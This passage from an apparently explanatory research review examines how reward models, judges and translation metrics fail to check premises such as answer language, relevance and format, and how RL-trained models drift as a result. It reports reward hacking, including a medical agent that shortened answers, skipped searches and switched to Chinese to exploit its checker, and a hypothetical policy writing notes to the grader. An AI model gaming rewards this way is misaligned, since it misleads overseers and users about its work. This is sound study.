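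The results on A questions are more worrying for developers. GRPO never used these questions, and reasoning in Chinese made the model refuse them, but the switch to Chinese carried over to them anyway. A similar experiment used the names Alice and Bob instead of languages to mark the two modes. In four models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, accuracy fell to zero on the type of question left out of training.

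The experimenters built the link between Chinese and correct answers into the model, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works, but not how often such links arise in ordinary training. It also concerns the language of the model's reasoning, which users may never read.

Barzdukas and colleagues also analysed the case where two modes earn the same reward. In their simplified model, each mode is a fixed way of answering, and training changes only how often the policy uses it. If all modes earn the same, the policy doesn't change. But if two modes tie for the highest reward while others earn less, the more common of the two increases relative to the other. For example, if a policy starts with 60% good Ukrainian answers, 20% good English answers and 20% bad answers, then by the time training has reduced the bad answers to about 5%, 79% are good Ukrainian answers and 16% are good English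 ones. In this model, an indifferent reward strengthens whichever habit is already dominant, which at the start of training is usually meeting the premise. The effect depends on the type of update. With natural gradient ascent, another common type, the ratio between the two modes stays the same.

### Which blind spots stay harmless

A grader that gives an English answer the score its content deserves makes an error, because the user would rate that answer much lower. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classified such errors by their effect on training. They compared the reward that training uses with the true reward and worked out which outputs gain probability. Applied to English answers that a user would reject, their results are as follows:

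| Score and frequency of the English answer | Type of error | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The policy almost never produces it at the start | Benign | Almost none |
| It scores below the policy's average at the start | Benign | It generally loses probability |
| It scores above that average but below the best Ukrainian answer, and is more common than that answer at the start | Harmful | The policy can settle on it for a long time |
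| It scores above the best Ukrainian answer | Harmful | The policy can end up writing it |

In the group of eight, the average score was 3.0. An English answer with a content value of 0.7 would score 2.8 and lose probability, even though the reward ignores language. The two English answers in the table scored 3.6. A perfect Ukrainian answer would score 4.0, but if the policy hardly ever writes one, it can still settle on English.

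Errors in the reward can even help training. In one simulation, the best output received a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and all others −1. When the mediocre output started out more likely than the best one, the policy concentrated on it and stalled. When Shang and colleagues changed the mediocre output's reward to −1, the policy moved straight to the best output. For the kettle question, a grader that is too harsh on vague Ukrainian answers might therefore speed up training.

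Both benign cases have limits. Under the bound, the share of outputs small enough to be negligible shrinks exponentially with the length of training. This fits the mathematics runs described earlier, where models stopped boxing their answers mainly in long or fast training. An output that scores below average can also gain probability if the policy represents it much like outputs that score well. If the network represents good Ukrainian answers about chemistry much like English ones, reinforcing the Ukrainian answers could make English more likely too.

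The theory covers a simple policy with a single prompt and exact updates, so Shang and colleagues also tested it on language models. They trained four models against 13 reward models each and treated a separate reward model's scores as true quality. One version of ranking accuracy ignored wrongly ordered pairs when the worse answer scored below the policy's average. It was usually better than ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting which reward model would produce the best policy, but its correlation with the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to answers that the policy rarely writes did not reliably help, so these tests give less support to the idea that rare outputs have a benign effect.

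Another experiment concerns answers that are only partly right, such as a good answer in the wrong language. Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with GRPO on prompts with two formal constraints, for example that the response must start with a verb. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, whereas it learned both when rewarded only for meeting both at once. In other cases with a similar imbalance, half credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

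## Which premises do graders fail to check?

Some graders give high scores to text in the wrong language. This has been found in tests that change one property of a fixed output, as a violation pair does, although the clearest cases involve translation metrics and judges that are now several generations old. Reward models usually give lower scores to answers to a different question. For format and scope, the better-documented fault is that graders reward length and detail, which encourages a policy to break these premises rather than just allowing it to. Direct tests of the addressee premise seem to be rare.

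### Language

Translation gives the clearest test, since nobody disputes which language the output should be in. COMET, a widely used translation metric, is a neural network trained to predict human ratings. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. Developers take a language model pretrained on many languages and add a final layer that outputs a score. They train it on submissions to yearly translation contests, which people rated mostly on a scale from 0 to 100. COMET reads the source sentence, the translation and a reference translation, and learns to predict the rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Another version works without the reference.

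COMET's training ratings contain little evidence of how much to penalize the wrong language, because most of the rated texts were valid translations. Training on comparisons with a Bradley-Terry loss would have much the same result for a different reason. A property that all translations share cancels out of that loss, but not out of COMET's, because COMET learns ratings.

Zouhar and colleagues took one online system's translations of the same English texts into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese. They then scored each set as if it were a translation into one of the other two languages. For comparison, they also scored empty strings and fluent sentences in the right language that had nothing to do with the source. These are the average scores:

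| Output | Russian requested | Ukrainian requested | Chinese requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into the requested language | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.862 |
| Russian translation | | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Ukrainian translation | 0.797 | | 0.644 |
| Chinese translation | 0.536 | 0.540 | |
| Unrelated text in the requested language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Empty string | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

Every switch to another language lowers the COMET score, but the size of the penalty depends on how similar the languages are, which is a poor guide to whether the reader can use the text. If we treat unrelated text as worthless, a Ukrainian translation loses 14% of the value of a correct one when the request is for Russian, and a Chinese translation loses 81%. When the request is for Ukrainian, a Russian translation loses only 7%. For Russian requests, the average score is 0.853 for Russian translations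 and 0.797 for Ukrainian ones, so some Russian translations probably score below the average Ukrainian one.

The version without a reference is less able to detect the wrong language, because it sees only the English source and the output, and neither specifies which language the user wanted. Zouhar and colleagues left this version out of the test for that reason. The test covers one translation system and three target languages, and part of each gap may reflect real differences in quality between the translations. Still, the test varies little besides the language, and MetricX's high score for a Korean translation in place of a Chinese one fits the same pattern. There is strong evidence that translation metrics do little to enforce the target language.

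Empty translations are an extreme case of the same lack of training examples. Under the rating guidelines, an empty translation should get 0 because it preserves no meaning. COMET gave empty translations more than 0.3 on average, and it scored 6 of 2,075 real English-to-Chinese translations below an empty translation of the same sentence. Zouhar and colleagues think COMET's training data probably contained no empty translations with a human score of 0.

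Developers can tell a judge, unlike a metric, which language to expect, but the judge may not enforce it. In *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained small open models to answer questions in several languages and had GPT-3.5 score each answer from 1 to 3. Their prompt asked the judge to consider that an answer should be in the language of the question, but the judge did not always do this, and gave a high score to at least one answer in another language. The researchers then used a language identification program to find mismatched answers and set their scores to 0. This lowered the scores of models trained only on English far more than those of the other models, so the judge had been giving the English-trained models credit for answers in the wrong language.

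A year later, *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (Raju, Jain et al., 2024) reported similar errors with GPT-4o as the judge. In one example, the user asked for an explanation in Hungarian of how the economy works. GPT-4o rated a detailed English answer with bulleted lists above a short Hungarian one, so it missed even a stated requirement. Raju and colleagues changed their prompt to explicitly penalise answers in the wrong language.

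The Hungarian example has at least two explanations. The judge may have favoured English itself, or it may have ignored language and rewarded detail. The English answer was also longer, so either would lead to the same choice. Telling them apart would require a violation pair whose answers match in content, length and layout.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) conclude that such models fail to penalise text in an unwanted language. They collected 2,506 human-scored answers to questions in Korean, read 15% of them, and found characters or sentences that were not Korean in 149. On these 149 answers, several judges departed from the human scores in a different way than on the full set. Son and colleagues also compared Prometheus 2, an open judge trained mainly on English, with the model it was built from. The answers that only Prometheus 2 misjudged contained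 766 English characters on average, against 673 for those that only the original model misjudged. The difference is modest, and the answers may have differed in other ways too.

These studies show that judges have failed to notice when a response was in the wrong language. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are now old models, and current judges follow instructions better, so the studies are weak evidence of how often judges make this mistake today.

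### When language should not count

Whether a judge should penalise an answer for being in the wrong language depends on what the score is for, and two sets of grading instructions from October 2026 take opposite positions. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety test for African languages, has its judge rate linguistic quality separately from safety, and counts linguistic quality as poor if the answer is in the wrong language, incoherent or incomplete. The instructions also cover answers that fail to help with a harmful request only because they are in the wrong language, which would otherwise look like successful refusals.

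In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) studied whether models know when their own answers are correct. They asked questions in six languages, requested each answer in the same six, and told their judge not to penalise a different response language if the central fact was right. In a sample checked by human reviewers, only 61.4% of the answers were in the requested language, and only 34.0% when that language was English. If the judge had marked the other answers wrong, it would have measured instruction-following as well as knowledge. Ignoring the response language was therefore right for this experiment, but the same judge would provide a poor reward for a chat assistant.

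Even with the instruction, the judge agreed with the human reviewers more often on answers in the requested language (81.5%) than on answers in another language (74.3%) or a mix of languages (70.2%). The mismatched answers may have been harder to judge, since models often switch out of a language they handle badly.

Answering in the language of the question is only a default, even when the user doesn't request a language. Chen and colleagues mention translation and code as exceptions. A developer who builds this premise into a grader needs to specify when it applies, because a user who asks in Ukrainian for an English cover letter wants the letter in English.

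### The same answer in 23 languages

A grader can also give different scores to the same content in different languages, even when every answer is in the language of its question. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested four judges and four reward models on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer, and on professional translations of it into 22 other languages. The judges scored answers from 1 to 5, and their average score for the same material differed by about half a point between languages. Their scores were among the highest in Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic, and among the lowest in English, French, Italian and Spanish. The reward models tended to give higher scores in languages with less web text, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between score and amount of text.

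Zhou and colleagues set a single threshold for accepting answers scored by one reward model, Skywork-LLaMA-8B. The threshold let through 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, although the model ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly. Ranking accuracy does not reveal this difference because both answers in a pair are in the same language. One prompt asks why free speech leads to hate speech. The worse answer, which accepts the loaded premise, scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian.

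The difference between languages seems to arise partly because graders score text higher when they are less certain about it. But language still predicted the score after Zhou and colleagues controlled for uncertainty, and the relationship between uncertainty and score was inconsistent within a single language. A grader can also learn the usual score for a language along with what makes a translation good, which may be another cause. When Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET without the lowest-rated quarter of the English-to-German examples, its average score for the same German translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790.

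Zhou and colleagues warn that a policy might get a higher reward by switching to a language that graders score generously. Their test does not settle this, because they translated the prompt and the answer together. If the bonus depends on the prompt's language, every answer to that prompt receives it, and it cancels when GRPO compares the answers in a group. If it depends on the answer's language, switching could raise the reward, but only if the new language scores higher. The Skywork model scores Ukrainian higher than English, so the bonus would help keep the kettle answer in Ukrainian, and the policy would instead be pushed to switch languages when people write in English.

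The evidence is therefore weaker for general reward models than for translation metrics. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Razin and colleagues, in the translation experiment described earlier, compared an answer in the right language with the same answer in the wrong one.

### Answering the question that was asked

People readily notice when an answer responds to a different question. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid raters to score the output of several language models and, as an attention check, included answers that the same model had written for another prompt. The raters scored such an answer below the other one in the pair more than 97% of the time. It is less clear that a learned grader does the same, since its training data rarely include such answers.

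Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested reward models that estimate whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. A language model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Xu and colleagues then repeated the selection with the question deleted, and again with a question from a different problem in its place. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four sets of problems. "No selection" means the language model wrote a single solution.

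| Reward model | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama, scores the whole solution | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, scores each step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

The two Llama-based models kept about three quarters of the benefit of selecting among eight solutions when they were not shown the question. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is coherent more than whether it solves the problem. But a worked solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and shows what is being calculated, so a reader could often judge it without the question too. All eight solutions were also attempts at the same problem, so the question would add little information about which was best.

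The last column shows that these models do use the question when given one. With the wrong question, the Llama-based models chose solutions that were slightly worse than a single unselected attempt. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues changed only the numbers in the question, which changed the smaller Skywork model's scores more than deleting the question did.

A newer test had much more favourable results. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six general reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to score answers from a public dataset, each under its own prompt and four prompts drawn at random. The reward models gave the highest score to the answer's own prompt for 88% to 99% of answers, compared with 20% expected from guessing. A random prompt lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, depending on the model.

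The result cannot be due to some prompts getting higher scores whatever the answer, because a random prompt is as likely to raise the score in this way as to lower it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also replaced the answers with a stock reply thanking the user for the question, and the original prompt then came first only as often as expected by chance.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Xu and colleagues base theirs mainly on deleting the question, which leaves nothing for the answer to contradict, whereas *Poolwise* replaces the question with a different one. The papers also measure different outcomes. A reward model could lower the scores of all eight solutions by three standard deviations because they do not fit the question, and still rank them in the same order. The lower scores would count as success in the *Poolwise* test, but Xu and colleagues would find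 that the wrong question made no difference, because the ranking did not change.

Readers may still disagree about the smaller Skywork model, whose choices got only slightly worse with the wrong question. But selecting answers with this model gained less than two points to begin with, which leaves little room to measure a loss. The grader's training could also matter, because a model trained to check mathematics may be less likely to learn about relevance than one trained on general conversation.

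For training, the important comparison is between an answer to the question and an answer to a different question, both under the same prompt. *Poolwise* instead kept the answer and changed the prompt. But if the pairings are random, the average penalty is the same whether one swaps the prompt or the answer, so the *Poolwise* results suggest that a policy would lose reward by ignoring the question entirely.

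A policy is more likely to drift to a nearby question than to an unrelated one, such as explaining how limescale forms when the user wants to remove it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski came closest to testing this when they used a language model to write prompts that were related to the original but asked for something else. These prompts lowered the scores by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations. For five of the six reward models, this was half to three quarters of the penalty for a random prompt. For the sixth, Tulu-3, both penalties were about 1.1, the smallest in the test. A much better written answer to the wrong question might offset a penalty of that size.

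The penalty also depends on how the input is formatted. Five of the six models expect a marker at the end of the text. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left it out, the penalty for a random prompt shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of these five models. A developer who makes a small formatting mistake could therefore lose much of the protection without noticing.

They also trained their own small reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss, on pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt. A 1.7-billion-parameter model still scored answers about 2 standard deviations lower when they were placed under random prompts. Its training pairs hardly tested the premise that an answer should respond to its prompt, but the model generalized in the right direction, perhaps because some of the rejected answers were off topic.

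### Format and scope

Hosking and colleagues also examined which errors affect overall human scores. One group of raters marked 900 outputs for ten types of error, and another group gave the same outputs overall scores from 1 to 5. They then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered scores the most, factual errors lowered them much less, and four types of error received no weight.

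Those four were also the rarest, each occurring in fewer than 1% of outputs. Hosking and colleagues expect raters to mind harmful or ungrammatical answers, but there were too few such answers to show an effect. The regression also sets small contributions to exactly zero. These ratings from real people show the same gap as the kettle example, where the weight for language was missing.

Scope errors were rare enough that Hosking and colleagues dropped them from their next experiment. Their scope category covers answers that go beyond what a chatbot can do, such as claiming personal opinions or offering to make a phone call, but not answers that do more than the user asked for. Their formatting category covers only requirements stated in the prompt. The study therefore explains how a reward model's scores could end up unaffected by format and scope, but it does not measure whether this happens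 in any reward model.

Long answers are common in the data, and graders often score them higher. Singhal and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Xu and colleagues, found a strong correlation between reward scores and text length. This correlation alone doesn't prove a bias, since a longer answer often contains more that the user needs. Raju and colleagues found stronger evidence on programming tasks. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, seemed to prefer answers with detailed explanations even when the code was worse, and models that chatted well beat models that were better at programming. They then told the judge to focus on correctness over style.

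A grader that rewards length, rather than merely ignoring scope, directly encourages the policy to put the kettle instructions inside a long guide to kitchen appliances. Length bias can affect almost every group of answers, because answers to the same prompt nearly always differ in length, whereas they may rarely switch language.

Headings and bulleted lists are harder to assess, because they tend to come with longer and more thorough answers. *DynaCF* (2026) proposes a way to isolate such features. It starts with a preference pair and rewrites the chosen answer so that its formatting, wordiness or tone becomes neutral while its content stays the same. The rejected answer does not change. The two quantities of interest are the lead of the chosen answer before and after the rewrite:

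m = r(chosen) − r(rejected)

m′ = r(rewritten) − r(rejected)

The absolute difference between m and m′ measures how much the reward depends on the surface feature, and a negative m′ means the reward model has reversed its ranking. For example, if an answer with headings leads by 1.5 (m = 1.5) and the same advice in plain paragraphs trails by 0.2 (m′ = −0.2), the difference is 1.7 and the ranking has reversed.

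Since the measure is an absolute value, it shows how strongly a grader depends on form but not which form it favors. It also counts all dependence on form as a fault, which is reasonable if the user would be equally happy with either version. But when the user needs a particular format, a grader has to depend on form to enforce that premise. Otherwise it would score cleaning steps written in a machine-readable data format as highly as steps a person can follow at the sink.

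The test in *RMGAP* (2026) starts with four responses and adds a prompt for each, describing a realistic situation in which that response is the most suitable. The prompts never name the style they call for. In the kettle example, one user might be standing at the sink with wet hands and another preparing a leaflet for tenants. Because the best response changes with the prompt, a reward model that always favours the same one is right for only one prompt in four. This comes closer to testing an unstated format premise than measuring how much formatting matters in general does.

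Graders may also learn a preference for style from the people who label the data. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to sound more or less assertive, then compared the raters' error marks with their own careful checks. The raters missed more factual errors in assertive answers. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), though this may be because better answers sound more confident. A reward model that copies these judgements accurately will reward a confident tone, and doing so will raise its measured accuracy on held-out human labels.

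### The addressee

The closest thing to a test of the addressee premise comes from research on demographic bias. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) sampled 16 responses to each prompt and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model, once under the original prompt and once after changing the race or gender in it. It kept only responses that the same swap would leave unchanged, so any change in score had to come from the prompt.

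The reward model gave the same response a higher score under prompts with a white or male attribute. This is a serious flaw if a developer uses the scores to compare answers across prompts, for example to choose training data. It doesn't affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt, because they all receive the same bonus.

There was also a smaller effect: on average, a response scored higher with the prompt it was written for than with the swapped prompt, by about 0.09 points when the swap changed race and 0.15 when it changed gender. The reward model's scores therefore depend partly on how well a response fits the person described in the prompt, even when the response never mentions race or gender.

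That is still far from checking whether an answer is addressed to the user. A direct test would score the kettle answer with and without a closing note to the grader that the answer is complete. If the version with the note scored higher, the policy could earn reward by writing to the grader instead of the user.

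## Do models trained on such rewards switch languages?

Some do. In the clearest case, a translation model whose only reward was a learned quality metric ended up producing nearly all of its output in the wrong language. The evidence on chat models trained with preference pairs is older and weaker. The most detailed studies concern mathematics, where a verifier grades the answers, so they show what can happen when the reward doesn't depend on language, but not how learned rewards usually behave.

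### A translation reward that ignores the target language

Liu and colleagues wanted to improve translation between languages for which few human translations exist. They started from LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open model with 8 billion parameters that covers about 100 languages. Their training data were news sentences in about two dozen languages, including Ukrainian, without translations. They kept the language pairs in which the model translated badly but not hopelessly, took 250 sentences for each, and trained the model on these sentences with GRPO.

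In the simplest version of the experiment, the score came from MetricX alone. The prompt specified the target language, but MetricX received only the source sentence and the output, so it could not penalize a good translation into the wrong language. In the earlier example of a translation into Chinese, it scored the Korean output between two flawed Chinese ones, and an English paraphrase only slightly lower, at −3.08. xCOMET, another learned metric, gave the Korean output 97.90 out of 100, compared with 89.97 for the Chinese output that repeated itself and 81.06 for the one with an invented clause.

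This training raised the share of wrong-language outputs from 7.67% to 92.43%. Part of the rise may come from copies of the source sentence, which can get perfect scores and also count as wrong-language output. MetricX's failure to penalize the wrong language could explain the rest. Liu and colleagues had chosen language pairs in which the model was weak, so switching to a language it handled better would often have produced a better translation, which MetricX would have scored higher. The average output also shrank from 83 tokens to 40, while human translations of the same sentences averaged 62. This fits a switch to languages such as English, which need fewer tokens, but leaving out content would also shorten the output.

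Liu and colleagues then added two terms to the reward. One is a language check by GlotLID, a program that recognises more than 1,600 languages. The other is an alignment score, which uses a separate multilingual model to match words in the output with words in the source. If P is the share of output words that have a match and R is the share of source words that have one, then

alignment = 2PR / (P + R)

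Invented material lowers P and omissions lower R. The full reward is

- −25, if the output is in the wrong language
- MetricX score + 20 × alignment, otherwise

An output in the wrong language scores −25, the bottom of the MetricX scale. No output in the right language can score lower, because the alignment score is never negative. A rule that gives the lowest score to any output that breaks a premise is called a gate. With this gate, the Korean translation scores −25 instead of −2.36. Another program masks words from other languages before the alignment step, so that the model can't earn alignment points by copying source words into its translation.

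The next table shows what each term contributed. spBLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores here are averaged over translations into and out of a few main languages, including English, Arabic and Swahili.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length (tokens) | spBLEU, out of main languages | spBLEU, into main languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 | 18.81 |
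| MetricX | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 | 3.27 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 | 13.71 |
| MetricX, language check and alignment | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 | 20.87 |

With the language check alone, the model returned to the right language, but its translations overlapped less with human ones than before training because it added material that was not in the source. xCOMET scores did not reflect this problem. They were slightly higher for this version than for the one with all three terms, even when wrong-language outputs were given the minimum score. Human raters preferred the final model to the original in 42% of cases from Azerbaijani to Portuguese and 51% from English to Kannada, and most of the remaining cases were ties.

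This is strong evidence that a learned reward can cause a model to switch languages. The effect is very large, and it disappears when the reward includes the missing premise and the rest of the training stays the same. But the comparison covers only one model, and a grader that isn't given the target language is an extreme case, since a general reward model at least receives the user's prompt.

In a preliminary run, a much smaller Qwen model failed in a different way, giving the translation twice in every output. MetricX can also take a human reference translation as a third input, and Liu and colleagues think it treated the repeated text as a reference. Their larger models did not repeat the translation.

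### A medical agent that answered in Chinese

Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, trained an agent to answer medical questions with the help of a search tool. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, and all the training data were in English. A checker split each answer into separate claims and decided whether the retrieved texts supported each one, contradicted it or did neither. The reward was

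reward = base × (1 + φ) + format penalty

The base reward depends on how well the answer matches a written reference and whether it is long enough. The checker's verdicts determine φ, which runs from −1 to 1. Full support doubles the base reward, and full contradiction reduces it to zero.

With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the agent found one shortcut after another. Ji and colleagues responded to each in turn:

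| Shortcut | Extent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Very short answers | Average length fell from 394 to 130 characters | A penalty for answers under 50 characters or without the required tags |
| No searching | 98% of answers used no search | A bonus of 0.1 for searching |
| Short answers again | Average length fell to 141 characters, from 216 after the penalty | Limits on searches, checks and turns, depending on how hard the question looked |
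| Answers in Chinese | 64.4% of answers | "Always respond in English" in the prompt, and training from scratch |

The last change removed the Chinese answers.

The later shortcuts may not have depended on the earlier fixes, although Ji and colleagues describe each fix as exposing the next shortcut. A run without any of the fixes went through the same changes in the same order. Answers became short at about step 60, searches declined at about step 110, and text in other languages appeared at about step 140. A shorter run might therefore never have reached the language switch.

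It is less clear why the agent chose Chinese. Ji and colleagues suggest that Chinese answers avoided contradictions, because the checker's prompt was written for English, and that they matched the references about as well as English answers did. Their reward formula makes the second point doubtful. The references are in English, so a Chinese answer should share very few words with them. A full-length English answer with typical overlap has a base reward of about 0.22, of which 0.17 comes from its length, while a Chinese answer of the same length would get only the 0.17. To earn the same reward, the Chinese answer would need 1 + φ to be about 30% higher. This could happen if the checker was much more lenient on Chinese text, which could be tested by giving it the same answers in both languages. Without such a test, it is unclear whether the grader rewarded the switch or the model fell back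 on a habit from its Chinese training data.

The successful fix probably worked by removing the first condition for drift, since training cannot reinforce Chinese answers that the model never writes. The fix did not add a language term to the reward.

Replacing the checker also prevented the problem. When Ji and colleagues used a small classifier trained on clinical text, the model did not switch languages or take any of the other shortcuts. The classifier found support for 54% of claims, compared with 86% for GPT-4o-mini. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B did not switch to Chinese either, though only half of Llama's answers kept the required tags when GPT-4o-mini was the checker. Each configuration was trained only once, so this study is much weaker evidence than the translation experiment, but it does show that a model can drift away from English as well as towards it.

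### What preference training did to chat models in 2024

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) came closer to ordinary chat training. It introduced the Language Confusion Benchmark, which tests whether models answer in the right language across 15 languages. In one part, the user writes in some language and expects an answer in it without saying so, while in the other, the user writes in English and asks for an answer in another language. An answer passes the line-level test if every line is in the right language, and the word-level test if it also contains no stray words, such as an English word in a Korean sentence.

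They trained the base version of Command R, a model from the company Cohere, first on example answers and then on preference pairs. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed:

| Training | Language unstated, lines | Language unstated, words | Language stated, lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 86.2 | 98.7 | 1.1 |
| English examples | 77.8 | 96.2 | 78.3 |
| English examples, then English pairs | 74.3 | 90.9 | 85.7 |
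| Multilingual examples | 98.3 | 95.5 | 78.2 |
| Multilingual examples, then multilingual pairs | 98.9 | 93.4 | 89.4 |

Preference training on English pairs made the model better at answering in a requested language but worse at keeping to the default language when none was requested. This would be expected if the pairs taught it to follow instructions but carried no information about the default. However, the drop in whole lines was only 3.5 points, and the English examples had already caused a larger drop. When half of the preference data was multilingual, the 3.5-point drop did not occur.

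Stray words became more common after preference training in both cases. Marchisio and colleagues tentatively suggest that this happens because some methods of preference training lower the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answers, which makes words that appear in neither relatively more likely. If they are right, the preferences of the raters and the grader did not cause the stray words.

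Several models released at the time had much larger problems. In six languages, including Arabic, Korean and Vietnamese, the line-level pass rate was 98.5% for the base version of Llama 2 70B and 6.0% for the chat version. For Llama 3 70B, the rates were 94.7% and 12.1%. These chat versions had gone through several kinds of training, so the comparison cannot show how much of the damage came from a reward model. Marchisio and colleagues suspected that the cause was mostly English training data, and their experiment with Command R supports that.

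Other models from the same period almost always replied in the user's language. Llama 3.1 70B did so on 99.0% of prompts across all 15 languages, Command R+ on 99.2% and GPT-4o on 98.9%. The methods of 2024 could therefore prevent the failure, and the poor results for Llama 2 and Llama 3 are weak evidence about chat models today.

### Verifiers ignore language by design

A verifier that checks only the final number gives the same reward whatever language the response is in. Any language drift under such a reward must come from the other conditions, so verifiers test the mechanism more cleanly than reward models do.

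*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model of that name, describes an early case. DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero, rewarding it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. R1-Zero became much better at mathematics, but it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. The KL penalty could do little to prevent this because its weight was only 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so any drift up to that point became part of the new baseline.

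For R1, DeepSeek added a language consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. It tested this reward on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Language consistency gradually got worse during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Mathematics results were about the same in both runs, while coding results were slightly worse with the reward.

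*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) studies the effect in more detail and calls it cross-lingual collapse. The experiments used GRPO to train three small models on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, translated into five languages, with a reward for correct answers. The models were OLMo-2 (1 billion parameters), Llama-3.2 (3 billion) and Qwen-2.5 (1.5 billion). The table shows the percentage of words in the language of the question after training, with the gain in accuracy in percentage points in brackets.

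| Language | OLMo-2 | Llama-3.2 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.3 (+34.3) | 94.1 (+7.4) | 92.9 (+1.3) |
| Japanese | 2.3 (+45.4) | 96.4 (+6.6) | 95.8 (+7.5) |
| Korean | 14.3 (+39.9) | 82.4 (+14.5) | 94.3 (+3.5) |
| Thai | 1.4 (+27.2) | 84.1 (+16.3) | 8.3 (+31.7) |
| Ukrainian | 0.3 (+37.8) | 0.3 (+17.1) | 99.3 (+4.9) |

Llama's share of Ukrainian words fell from more than 80% to 0.3%, mostly between steps 100 and 250, and its accuracy rose sharply over the same period. The count is based on script, so it would not show a switch from Ukrainian to Russian, but 97% of Llama's words were English by the end of training.

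The seven runs that switched to English also had the largest gains in accuracy, from 17.1 to 45.4 points. No other run gained more than 16.3. We would expect this if the models switched because they could solve more problems in English. A test of a larger OLMo-2 model, with 7 billion parameters, supports this explanation. Before training on Chinese problems, the model solved 36% of the test problems in English but not in Chinese. After training, that share fell to 10%, and the model could also solve in English 96% of the problems it solved from a Chinese prompt. The training seems to have given the model access to its English skills more than it improved its reasoning in Chinese.

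### Why some models kept their language

The authors relate the differences to how much text exists in each language, since Llama switched only in Ukrainian and Qwen only in Thai, and both languages have less text. That cannot be the whole explanation, because each model kept to the other of these two languages. Results from larger models did not explain the differences either. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 switched to English in both Chinese and Korean, while Llama-3.1, with 8 billion parameters, kept more than 90% of its words in the right language in both.

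Answering Ukrainian questions in English could have doubled Qwen's reward, because before training it solved 74% of the problems in English and only 35% in Ukrainian. It did not switch. Fewer than 1% of the words in its answers to Ukrainian questions were English at the start, so training had almost nothing to reinforce. In Thai, where Qwen did switch, the English share started at about 9%, higher than in any of its other languages. Llama's English share started highest in Ukrainian, at 16%, and Ukrainian was the only language it switched away from. The 16% figure is uncertain, because another table in the same paper implies that nearly all of Llama's words were Ukrainian at the start. If the figure is right, the pattern agrees with the update formula given earlier, in which a breach that almost never occurs hardly spreads, even if it would earn a much higher reward.

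The paper also changed how often Llama wrote in English during training by adjusting temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses unlikely words. At a temperature of 1.0, Llama's use of Ukrainian collapsed. At 0.8, 81% of its words stayed Ukrainian, and its accuracy was 65.6% instead of 70.9%. Excluding the least likely words had a similar effect. Marchisio and colleagues had already found that raising the temperature of a finished model, Command R, from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced the share of its answers without stray English words from 96.3% to 86.5%. Training often uses a temperature of 1.0 to get varied answers, but this also produces more answers in the wrong language, which training can then reinforce.

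Harder problems made Qwen switch in a language that it had kept before. After 2,000 steps on GSM8K in Korean, 94% of its words were Korean. When the training also included a harder set of problems, the result was very different:

| | GSM8K only | With harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| Korean words on GSM8K | 94.0% | 14.5% |
| Correct answers on GSM8K | 43.1% | 47.5% |
| Korean words on a harder test | 86.5% | 2.1% |
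| Correct answers on the harder test | 27.1% | 46.7% |

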